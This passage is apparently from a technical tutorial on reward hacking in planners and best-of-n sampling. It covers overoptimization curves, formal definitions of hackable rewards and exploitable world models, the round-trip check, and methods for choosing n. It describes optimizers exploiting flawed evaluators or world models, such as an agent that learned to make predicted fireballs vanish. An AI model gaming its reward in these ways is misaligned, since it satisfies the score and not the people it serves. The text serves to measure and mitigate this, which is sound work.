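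2. **Run the controls.** These are the proposal policy without search, the planner with equal weights, and the planner with the true reward. If the planner with the true reward also does badly, the cause lies in the horizon, the proposals or the world model. Where no true reward exists, the best substitute is an evaluator trained on different labels from different people, although it may share some of the original's errors.

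3. **Vary the strength of the search.** Start with no search and go past the setting that the deployed system will use. Plot true return and the evaluator's score against KL divergence or the number of candidates. Exploitation shows up as a gap that widens between the learned reward and the true one. Ten runs per setting can reveal a large effect but can't establish safety, since ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of about 25%.

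4. **Rank a sample of the planner's own proposals.** In a simulator, the tester can run candidates from the same starting state, as Yuan and colleagues did. Otherwise a person can compare pairs. If c is the share of pairs that the evaluator and the tester rank the same way, and returns are roughly normally distributed, then ρ = sin(π(c − ½)). A share of 73% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.66, and a share of 52% to about 0.07. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on c is about ten percentage points, enough to tell those two apart but not to tell 0.07 from zero.

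The person who ranks the proposals should not be the one who labelled the training data. In Bakshi and Bose's experiment, one of the labellers ranked 100 pairs of proposals, and the result made the reward model trained on that person's labels look more reliable than it was. Both labellers also called about 70% of these pairs ties. Leaving out the ties inflates c, because the pairs that people can decide are easier.

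The sample should include states that only hard search reaches. In almost every setting where Bakshi and Bose found exploitation, the reward model ranked proposals worse in those states than in states the imitation policy visits.

5. **Inspect the winners.** Run the search at full strength many times, and watch the episodes with the highest scores and those with the lowest true return. A person watching the drawer experiment would quickly notice the arm pulling at empty air in front of the handle. Look at the worst decisions as well as the average. In most of Bakshi and Bose's settings, hard search chose good plans on average but lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true return at its worst state.

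## Plans that exploit errors in the world model

A planner with a perfect reward model can still choose badly because its world model can mispredict what a plan will lead to. Suppose a robot arm's world model wrongly predicts that a drawer slides open when the hand passes 2 cm above the handle. The reward model correctly gives an open drawer a high score, so the planner picks that movement, and the drawer stays shut. Like flaws in the evaluator, such errors can be rare and still determine which plan the planner picks. Bakshi and Bose avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using an exact simulator, but a planner outside games and simulators usually has to learn its world model.

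### An agent trained inside its own model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent for a game based on the shooter Doom without letting it practise in the game. The agent must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and its reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent dies. They then evolved a tiny controller, using the network's predictions in place of the game. Because the reward only counts steps, a wrong reward could not explain a gap between the agent's score in the model and its score in the game.

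In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the memory of the game's program.

They then varied a temperature that sets how much randomness the model adds to its predictions (it has nothing to do with the temperature in MPPI). The scores are averages over 100 games:

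| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the nearly perfect score in the model did no better in the real game than an agent that acts at random, which survives 210 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, a longer version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the predicted monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Raising the temperature made the predictions more random and the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing agents in the real game, and could not have chosen it from the model alone.

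Their agent was a trained policy, like Dreamer. A planner that searches the same kind of model can run into the model's errors at every decision.

### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

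J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

So a change of policy can increase the return under one reward function and decrease it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines a corresponding property for world models. It keeps the reward fixed and compares J₁, the return in the real environment, with J₂, the return that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if J₁ and J₂ rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

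Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of clean rooms.

Even the safer proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic half of the time, and does nothing otherwise, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot first.

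#### Large sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that contains some policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. They prove that two reward functions are always hackable on such a set unless the two functions rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for world models. Both results still hold if the set contains only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones.

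The newer proof covers rewards and world models together. If some small change to a policy raises its real return and lowers its predicted return, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no policy in a small region allows such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together there. Because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement extends from the region to all policies, so the world model ranks every policy correctly.

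Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount or involve policies that no search would ever reach. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a tester can measure. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Bakshi and Bose's comparison between hard search and the imitation policy is a similar test.

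#### Finite sets of policies

When the set of policies is finite, a useful safe proxy for the reward always exists. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into a reward that reverses some of its rankings. Before the first pair of policies swaps places, the two must tie. At that point, the reward function no longer distinguishes between them but has not reversed any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem. The theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and a learned reward model may not be one.

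A finite set of policies guarantees that an imperfect but safe reward function exists, but it does not guarantee the same for world models. In the counterexample, a task has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. Its three policies choose the rewarded action in both states, only in the first, or in neither. They rank in that order whatever the transitions between the states, so every world model ranks them correctly, and none has an imperfect but safe ranking. The example is not alarming in itself, because errors in the world model cannot change the ranking in this task. Which conditions would guarantee an imperfect but safe world model is an open question.

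### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks how far ahead a planner can look before reversals become large. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model's error δ is the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. A reversal counts only if the real returns and the predicted returns both differ by more than a tolerance ε. No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

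H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is ½ · (2 + √400), or 11.

The paper proves that no longer horizon is safe in general, using an example that amounts to the following. A walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls. One gait never falls, and the other has a 1% chance of falling at each step. The world model has the two the wrong way round, so δ is 0.01 and the planner picks the risky gait:

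| γ | Effective horizon | Return the model predicts | Return the robot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.990 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 333 | 77 |

The last row uses the discount from MuZero's Atari experiments and from DreamerV3. An error of one percentage point reduces the robot's return by 9% at the shortest horizon and by 77% at the longest.

Most models do better than this worst case. The paper compares four small pairs of models with δ between 0.14 and 0.81 and γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. The theorem's upper limits on the reversal for these pairs range from 5.6 to 8.8, but the actual reversals were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the largest δ did not have the largest reversal. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. In a continuous world, δ would treat a prediction that is off by a millimetre as completely wrong, so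 a robotics engineer can't simply use a measured error as δ.

### When longer search loses solved problems

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation in released world models that predict features of camera images. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, these planners score a plan by how close its predicted end is to a goal picture. The standard planner is the cross-entropy method, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, starting from the same state each time:

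| Task | Highest success rate after any round | Success after 30 rounds | Solved problems that the final plan fails | Success after 30 rounds with the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (move through a door) | 56% | 39% | 52% | 76% |
| Cube (robot arm) | 68% | 64% | 16% | 79% |
| TwoRoom (move through a door) | 80% | 77% | 7% | 81% |

The fourth column counts the problems solved by the plan from at least one round. Over the 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200, while the real cost reached its minimum early and then rose. On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds and had fallen to 28% after 60. Selecting candidates by predicted cost explains the decline. When the researchers executed two candidates after 10 rounds, the real difference in cost was 85% of the predicted difference. After 20 rounds, it was only 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's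 errors.

In the Wall environment, the errors were traced to faulty training data. The agent moves two units in the images for each unit of action, but the recorded positions change by only one. The trained model therefore underestimated movement by half, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's loss on held-out data still looked normal. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that a low prediction error can mislead because training measures how well predictions match recorded futures, while a planner needs the model to correctly rank many alternative futures from a single state.

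It was also hard to tell from the model's predictions which plans would fail. The best score that Tian and colleagues computed from them would identify a failing plan, when paired with a successful one, at most 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on the other two tasks.

#### The round-trip check

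A plan contains both actions and predicted states, and the two should agree. The check in Tian and colleagues' paper trains a small network on pairs of consecutive real states to work out which action led from one to the other. During planning, it does this for each pair of predicted states and compares the result with the action in the plan. The planner adds the mismatch r to the predicted cost c:

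new cost = c + β · (σ_c / σ_r) · r

The standard deviations σ_c and σ_r, taken over the candidates in the round, put the two terms on the same scale. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same place. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the five. On TwoRoom it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

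The check works if an exploiting plan's mismatch exceeds a sound plan's by enough to outweigh the advantage the model mistakenly gives the exploiting plan, so it doesn't have to identify bad plans. It adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. With MPPI on another released model, it raised success on Wall from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, a task in which joint torques don't simply add up, it raised success only from 37% to 41%.

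Longer search may eventually find plans that exploit the check too. With 60 rounds of search instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, though it stayed about the same on the other two tasks. The check also doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The check brought no significant gain in those six, and in one of them the success rate was 52% with the check and 67% without it.

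Replanning hides some of the damage. On Wall, the released procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. Success is then 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raises success from 70% to 81%.

### Repairing the model with human judgment

An engineer can also correct the world model itself. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two predicted movements looks more realistic. The question has to be about realism, not success at the task. If a world model lets an agent pass through a maze wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven, someone asked which attempt does the task better may choose the one through the wall. A reward model trained on that answer would make the exploitation worse.

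The training works like that of a reward model, except that the world model supplies the score. The score ℓ of a movement is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives it, and the predicted chance that a person finds movement A more realistic than B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training adjusts the world model until these chances match the answers. RENEW asks most of its questions about situations where several copies of the model make different predictions. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10×10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about random situations. In a 20×20 maze, it raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for random situations.

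In these experiments, the answers came from a program that knew the true next state, not from people, and such a program could have provided that state directly as training data. A model learned from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty in small puzzles, but didn't test whether a planner exploited the repaired model less. Even if the model predicts each move with 97.2% accuracy, it has only about a 75% chance of predicting a random ten-move plan correctly throughout, assuming errors are independent. The chance may be lower for plans chosen by a planner, which may favor plans that the model gets wrong.

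### Evidence that model errors often matter less

Several results suggest that exploiting errors in the world model is a smaller problem than the theorems imply. Hamrick and colleagues gained a median of only about 2 points by replacing MuZero's learned model with the true simulator. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made a similar replacement in methods that train a policy inside a learned model and penalize uncertain predictions. These methods then failed completely in most environments, even though the model no longer had errors, so model error can't be the whole reason that they need penalties.

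A planner that follows gradients might exploit a model's errors more than one that samples, because it can move straight towards whatever raises the predicted reward. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) looked for this effect in two simulated navigation tasks. The planner starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search, approximates the learned model near that plan with a simpler problem, solves that problem exactly, and repeats. Younger compared the return predicted for each executed plan with the return the robot then collected.

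Every planner overestimated its reward by about 2. The overestimate ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step horizon and from 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. The gradient-based planner's overestimate was within the range of the sampling planners' at 10 and 20 steps, and 0.02 above that range at 30 steps, a difference well within the margin of error. Younger found no evidence that the gradient-based planner exploits errors in the model more than the sampling planners do.

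This doesn't rule out that some of the planners exploit the model. An excess of 2 is large, given that the gradient-based planner averaged about 1.3 per episode on the easier task. Younger attributes the excess to the value function, whose training deliberately favors optimistic estimates. The result also depends on the sampled starting plan, since the same method without one was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps. The actions had only two dimensions, which leaves a gradient little room to find unusual combinations.

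### Telling a dynamics error from a reward error

Younger's measurement compares a prediction with real reward, so it combines the errors of the world model, the reward model and the value function. To separate them, a tester can rescore the executed trajectory with the same reward model. This takes three numbers for each plan: the score of the predicted trajectory, the score that the same reward model gives the trajectory that actually happened, and the true return. Here are invented results for three plans, all on one scale:

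| Score of the predicted trajectory | Score of the executed trajectory | True return | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | world model |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | reward model |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | both |

Tian and colleagues calculated the true cost in their experiments with this kind of rescoring, applying the planner's own measure of distance to the image that the simulator produced. The gap between predicted and true cost suggested that the error came from the world model.

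The tester should execute the whole plan without replanning. Replanning changes the actions after the first step, so the predicted and actual scores differ even if the world model is perfect. If the environment is partly random, the tester should execute each plan several times and average the scores. Planners such as TD-MPC2 add a value estimate at the end of the plan, which the tester should recompute from the real final state.

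If a learned reward model uses a different scale from the true return, the tester can compare how the two rank a few dozen plans, ideally from the same starting state. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* restores a simulator to one state and executes several alternative action sequences from it. It also compares the model's hidden states with physical measurements, such as the position of a block. The physical measurements matter for planners that score images, because rescoring uses the same encoder for both trajectories. If the encoder confuses a failure with a success, both scores will look good and only the physical measurement will show the failure.

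## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It doesn't use a world model, so it has no world-model errors to exploit. The compute it needs grows in proportion to n. With n = 16, the system writes 8,000 words and runs the reward model 16 times to deliver one 500-word answer. Because the answers are independent, a system with enough hardware can generate them in parallel, and the user waits little longer than for a single answer.

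### The distribution of the selected answer

Suppose someone sorted all the answers the language model might write by their scores. An answer's percentile u is the probability that a random answer from the model scores no higher. If every answer is rare and no two scores tie, a random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

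density = n · uⁿ⁻¹

This is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of each answer, and it is never more than n. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, while an answer at the median becomes 1/2,048 as likely.

The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so

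KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Winner's average percentile | KL divergence of best-of-n | Lowest KL divergence that reaches the same average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 1.833 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.549 | 4.549 |

The figure of 5.5 in the first section is for putting all the weight on one of 256 candidates in a batch the planner has already drawn. Because the batch varies between attempts, the distribution of the final answer shifts less, by about 4.5.

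Researchers often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit on the divergence. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same answer twice in n attempts. If no answer has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the formula overstates the divergence at n = 16 by less than 0.005. With short answers it can be far off. If a model replies yes or no with equal probability, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is, but the formula gives 4.55 at n = 256.

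### Nearly the best trade-off, by the reward model's own ranking

Among all policies at a given KL divergence from the original model, the one with the highest predicted reward r multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λr) and rescales. MPPI weights its plans in the same way, except that MPPI's λ divides the reward. If r is the percentile u, the factor is proportional to exp(λu). Best-of-n's factor, n · uⁿ⁻¹, is exactly optimal for the reward log u. Near the top percentiles, log u is close to u − 1, so the two policies nearly coincide once n is large. The last column of the table shows how small the difference is.

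No one can sample directly from the optimal policy, because that would require scoring every possible answer. Best-of-n comes close to it using only n samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, which comes closer at small n by drawing one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers. Its KL divergence stays within 0.007 of the lowest possible, and its average number of answers doesn't have to be a whole number.

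In both cases the "reward" is the reward model's own ranking. Best-of-n efficiently finds answers that the reward model ranks highly, including those it overrates.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and called its score the gold score. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold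 score.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, and the best-of-n peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers because d grows slowly with n. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

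Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality declined less under hard selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) gained less from selection because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

Averages over many questions hide a lot of variation. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100 to 1,000 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest, though that answer's gold score was 0.8 lower than the sponge's. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

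#### How reinforcement learning differed

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach peak performance and to decline from it. In best-of-n, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect reward. The team concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize, although it works well within one method.

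When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted much like stopping training earlier. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

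These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold scores also came from a model, so the experiments could not detect errors that the gold model shared with human labellers or with the proxies. Later work corrected the KL formula and replaced the fitted curves with theorems that give the conditions required for quality to decline. Its practical results were also less uniform, since Gui and colleagues found a decline only on programming tasks.

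### When best-of-n is optimal for average reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a method can guarantee if it can only draw answers from a model and score them. They consider one prompt at a time and make these assumptions:

- The true reward and the predicted reward both lie between 0 and a known maximum.
- The reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, averaged over answers that the language model normally writes.
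- Some better policy exists, and the language model covers its answers to a degree C. This is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times likelier that policy makes them. If 5% of a model's answers are right and the better policy writes only those, C is 20.

A method's loss is how far its average true reward falls below the better policy's. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below ¼ · √C · ε when C is at least 16. For C = 20 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.056.

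If the maximum reward is 1, the loss of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / n + √n · ε

The first term reflects the risk of drawing no good answer and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from the reward model's errors. Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of n. The average error of the selected answer is therefore at most √n · ε. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.8 at n = 256, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

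With the best choice of n, the upper bound on best-of-n's loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the lower bound for any method is proportional to ε. Making the error 1,000 times smaller would therefore reduce the upper bound by a factor of about 100 and the lower bound by a factor of 1,000.

Best-of-n does match the ideal, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter assumption called uniform coverage, which requires that the better policy make no answer more than C times as likely as the language model does. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition. In the example with 5% right answers, the theory suggests an n of around 20 · log(1/0.05), or 60, though it doesn't specify the constant factor. The condition can fail in open-ended writing, where a better policy may make some texts enormously more likely.

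#### Separating the number of answers from the strength of selection

In best-of-n, a larger n both finds better answers and puts more trust in the reward model. Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, an algorithm that uses a separate setting, β, to control that trust. It draws n answers and uses them to find a threshold. It then draws more answers and accepts each with a probability that is zero below the threshold and rises in proportion to how far the score exceeds it. A smaller β makes selection stricter. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, and with the right β it matches the lower limit for any method, up to a constant factor. Finding the right β requires knowing C and ε, which an engineer usually doesn't know.

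One experiment compared best-of-n with inference-time pessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model called OASST. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while its predicted reward kept rising. With inference-time pessimism, accuracy and predicted reward both levelled off.

### Finding the peak from labelled answers

Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for choosing n from data. Their theory assumes that an answer's average true reward is a function r(u) of its percentile u under the proxy reward. As n grows, the selected answers come from a narrower range of top percentiles, so the effect of increasing n when n is already large depends on whether r(u) is still rising there. If r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, the average true reward of best-of-n either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or has a single peak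 at some n. They call that value of n the hacking threshold.

The single-peak result is stated for any bounded true reward, but it can fail if r(u) has two humps. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 30th and 70th percentiles and between the 98th and 99.8th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.44 at n = 2, 0.19 at n = 9 and 0.70 at n = 127, before falling again. Someone who stopped increasing n at the first decline would miss the higher peak.

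Their algorithm, HedgeTune, starts with a calibration sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores into percentiles and looks for the n at which

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes with n. The term 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n), which is 93.9% for n = 16, and positive above it, so a slightly larger n moves probability from answers below this percentile to answers above it. At the peak, the true reward gained above this percentile equals the true reward lost below it.

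The same approach can tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With three answers scoring 2.01, 2.00 and −1, ordinary best-of-n always returns the first. With λ = 1, the soft version returns the first 49% of the time, the second 48.5% and the third about 2%.

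Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 upwards. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on preferences from a gold reward model, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When quality peaked and then declined, tuning either n or λ avoided the decline. In some runs the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and the best setting was no selection. As in the 2022 study, "true" reward here means the score of another model.

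### Win rate instead of average reward

People who compare chatbots usually ask which of two answers is better, and most reward models learn from such comparisons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that theory should also measure quality by such comparisons. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. They also note that, in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the more complicated algorithm or needed fewer samples.

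The measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a random answer from the same model, with ties counting half. The reward model's error, ε, is the share of random pairs that it ranks wrongly. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor and does not require uniform coverage. The result still holds if the better policy puts some probability on answers that the language model almost never writes, but that probability adds to the loss.

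This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare answers with very high true reward, which barely affect the win rate. The win rate also doesn't show how severe a failure is, because a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one both count as one loss.

One step of Sriraman and Block's proof also shows how accurate a reward model has to be. By its own ranking, the winner beats a random answer with probability n/(n + 1). Since no answer becomes more than n times as likely, the true win rate can't be lower than that by more than nε:

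true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nε

If the reward model misranks 1% of pairs, this guarantee peaks at 81% with nine answers. If it misranks more than about 8%, as many reward models do, the guarantee never exceeds the 50% for a random answer. Real errors rarely follow the worst possible pattern, so best-of-n often does much better than the guarantee. Best-of-n is optimal only in the sense that no other method can have a substantially better guarantee.

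#### A variant that doesn't get worse with more answers

Sriraman and Block's variant draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. With N = 256 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top 16. Its loss in win rate is at most a constant times

E + Mε + 1/N

Here E is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the language model's probability. N appears only in the last term, so drawing more answers never weakens the guarantee. In this sense the variant removes reward hacking. But it doesn't correct the reward model, and it still relies on it too much if M is too large.

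In the earlier example of a rare flaw, best-of-n with 256 candidates chooses a flawed plan 40.1% of the time. Picking at random from the top 16 candidates instead reduces this to 3.2% and raises the average true quality from −0.81 to about 1.2. Best-of-n peaks slightly lower, at 1.08 with about 24 candidates. Drawing 2,560 candidates and picking at random from the top 160 would still return a flawed plan 3.2% of the time.

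M needs tuning just as n does. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern. They also prove that the algorithm of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their own variant, so the choice between the two depends on which measure matters to the builder.

### Best-of-n for robot actions

Bakshi and Bose tested best-of-n on their drawer and plate tasks. At each step, the system makes N noisy copies of the imitation policy's action, and a learned evaluator chooses one to execute. They trained evaluators on 500 or 2,000 synthetic comparisons:

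| | Drawer | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy's own action, no noise | 898 | 1,111 |
| One noisy action, no selection | 755 | 878 |
| Best of 16, evaluator trained on 500 pairs | 530 | 375 |

With 500 pairs, selection did much worse than taking a single noisy action from N = 16 upwards on both tasks, and it was worse from N = 4 on the plate task. With 2,000 pairs, it beat one noisy action at every N. A perfect evaluator only recovered the return of the action without noise, so in this setup the robot would have done at least as well taking that action as adding noise to create candidates and choosing among them. There is more to gain from selection with a language model, because its alternative answers may include one that is better than its usual answer.

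### Choosing n

As with the robots, a tester should plot true quality and the reward model's score, here against n on a logarithmic scale starting at n = 1. The test should use prompts that the reward model wasn't trained on. A judge that shares a bias with the reward model, such as favoring long answers, will make the true-quality curve look too good.

A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each n. One batch of N answers per prompt is enough. If i is an answer's rank by score, counting from the bottom, the probability that it wins in a random subset of n answers is

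(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n)

Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives the expected quality at every n up to N. The 2022 study used an estimator of this kind. For large n, though, the estimate depends on only a few top-scoring answers. When 1,000 labelled answers are converted into percentiles u and weighted by n · uⁿ⁻¹, they give about as much information as 121 independent winners at n = 16, but only about 8 at n = 256. If human judgments are expensive, most of them should go to the high-scoring answers.

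The true-quality curve is often nearly flat around its peak. In the flaw example, 16 candidates gave an average quality of 1.05, against 1.08 for the best number. If the difference per prompt has a standard deviation of 1, a test on 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, so it couldn't tell these two apart. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest n whose quality is within the margin of error of the best, because it takes less compute and leaves some distance from the point where quality starts to decline. If the curve is still rising at the largest n tested, the test hasn't found a peak.

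The tester should plot a separate curve for each main type of prompt, because an average over all prompts may combine coding questions, where quality declines early, with chat, where it keeps improving. The tester should also count serious failures among the winners, because neither win rate nor average quality reveals them reliably. Even if 300 winners contain no serious failure, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Changing the language model or the reward model also changes the percentiles, so the tester has to measure the curves again.

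A soft version is most useful when the score differences within a batch are often too small to mean anything, or when the best selection strength lies between n = 1 and n = 2. It also helps when the number of answers is fixed, as in a service that always draws 64 and can't easily change that, because tuning λ weakens the selection without changing the number of draws. Picking at random from the top 1/M of answers also weakens the selection, but it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and it suits a service whose N varies with the available hardware. If a smaller n is possible and reaches the same quality, ordinary best-of-n uses less compute than either method, because the system doesn't generate extra answers and then partly ignore their ranking. If true quality falls from the start as selection gets stronger, the system should return its first answer, and the effort should go into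 a better reward model.

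## Searching against verifiers

When an answer is either right or wrong, a system can replace the reward model with a verifier. Verifiers range from neural networks that guess whether a solution looks right to programs that check every step of a proof, so whether using one protects the system from evaluator exploitation depends on which kind it is.

| Checker | What it does | How a wrong answer gets through |
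|---|---|---|
| Outcome grader | a network scores a finished answer | it resembles correct answers from training |
| Process grader | a network scores each step of a solution | a bad step looks sound |
| Language-model judge | a general model reads the answer and gives a verdict | a fluent argument hides a gap |
| Tests or a scoring program | ordinary code runs the answer or measures it | the error lies where the code doesn't look |
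| Formal proof checker | a small program checks every logical step | the formal statement isn't the intended one |

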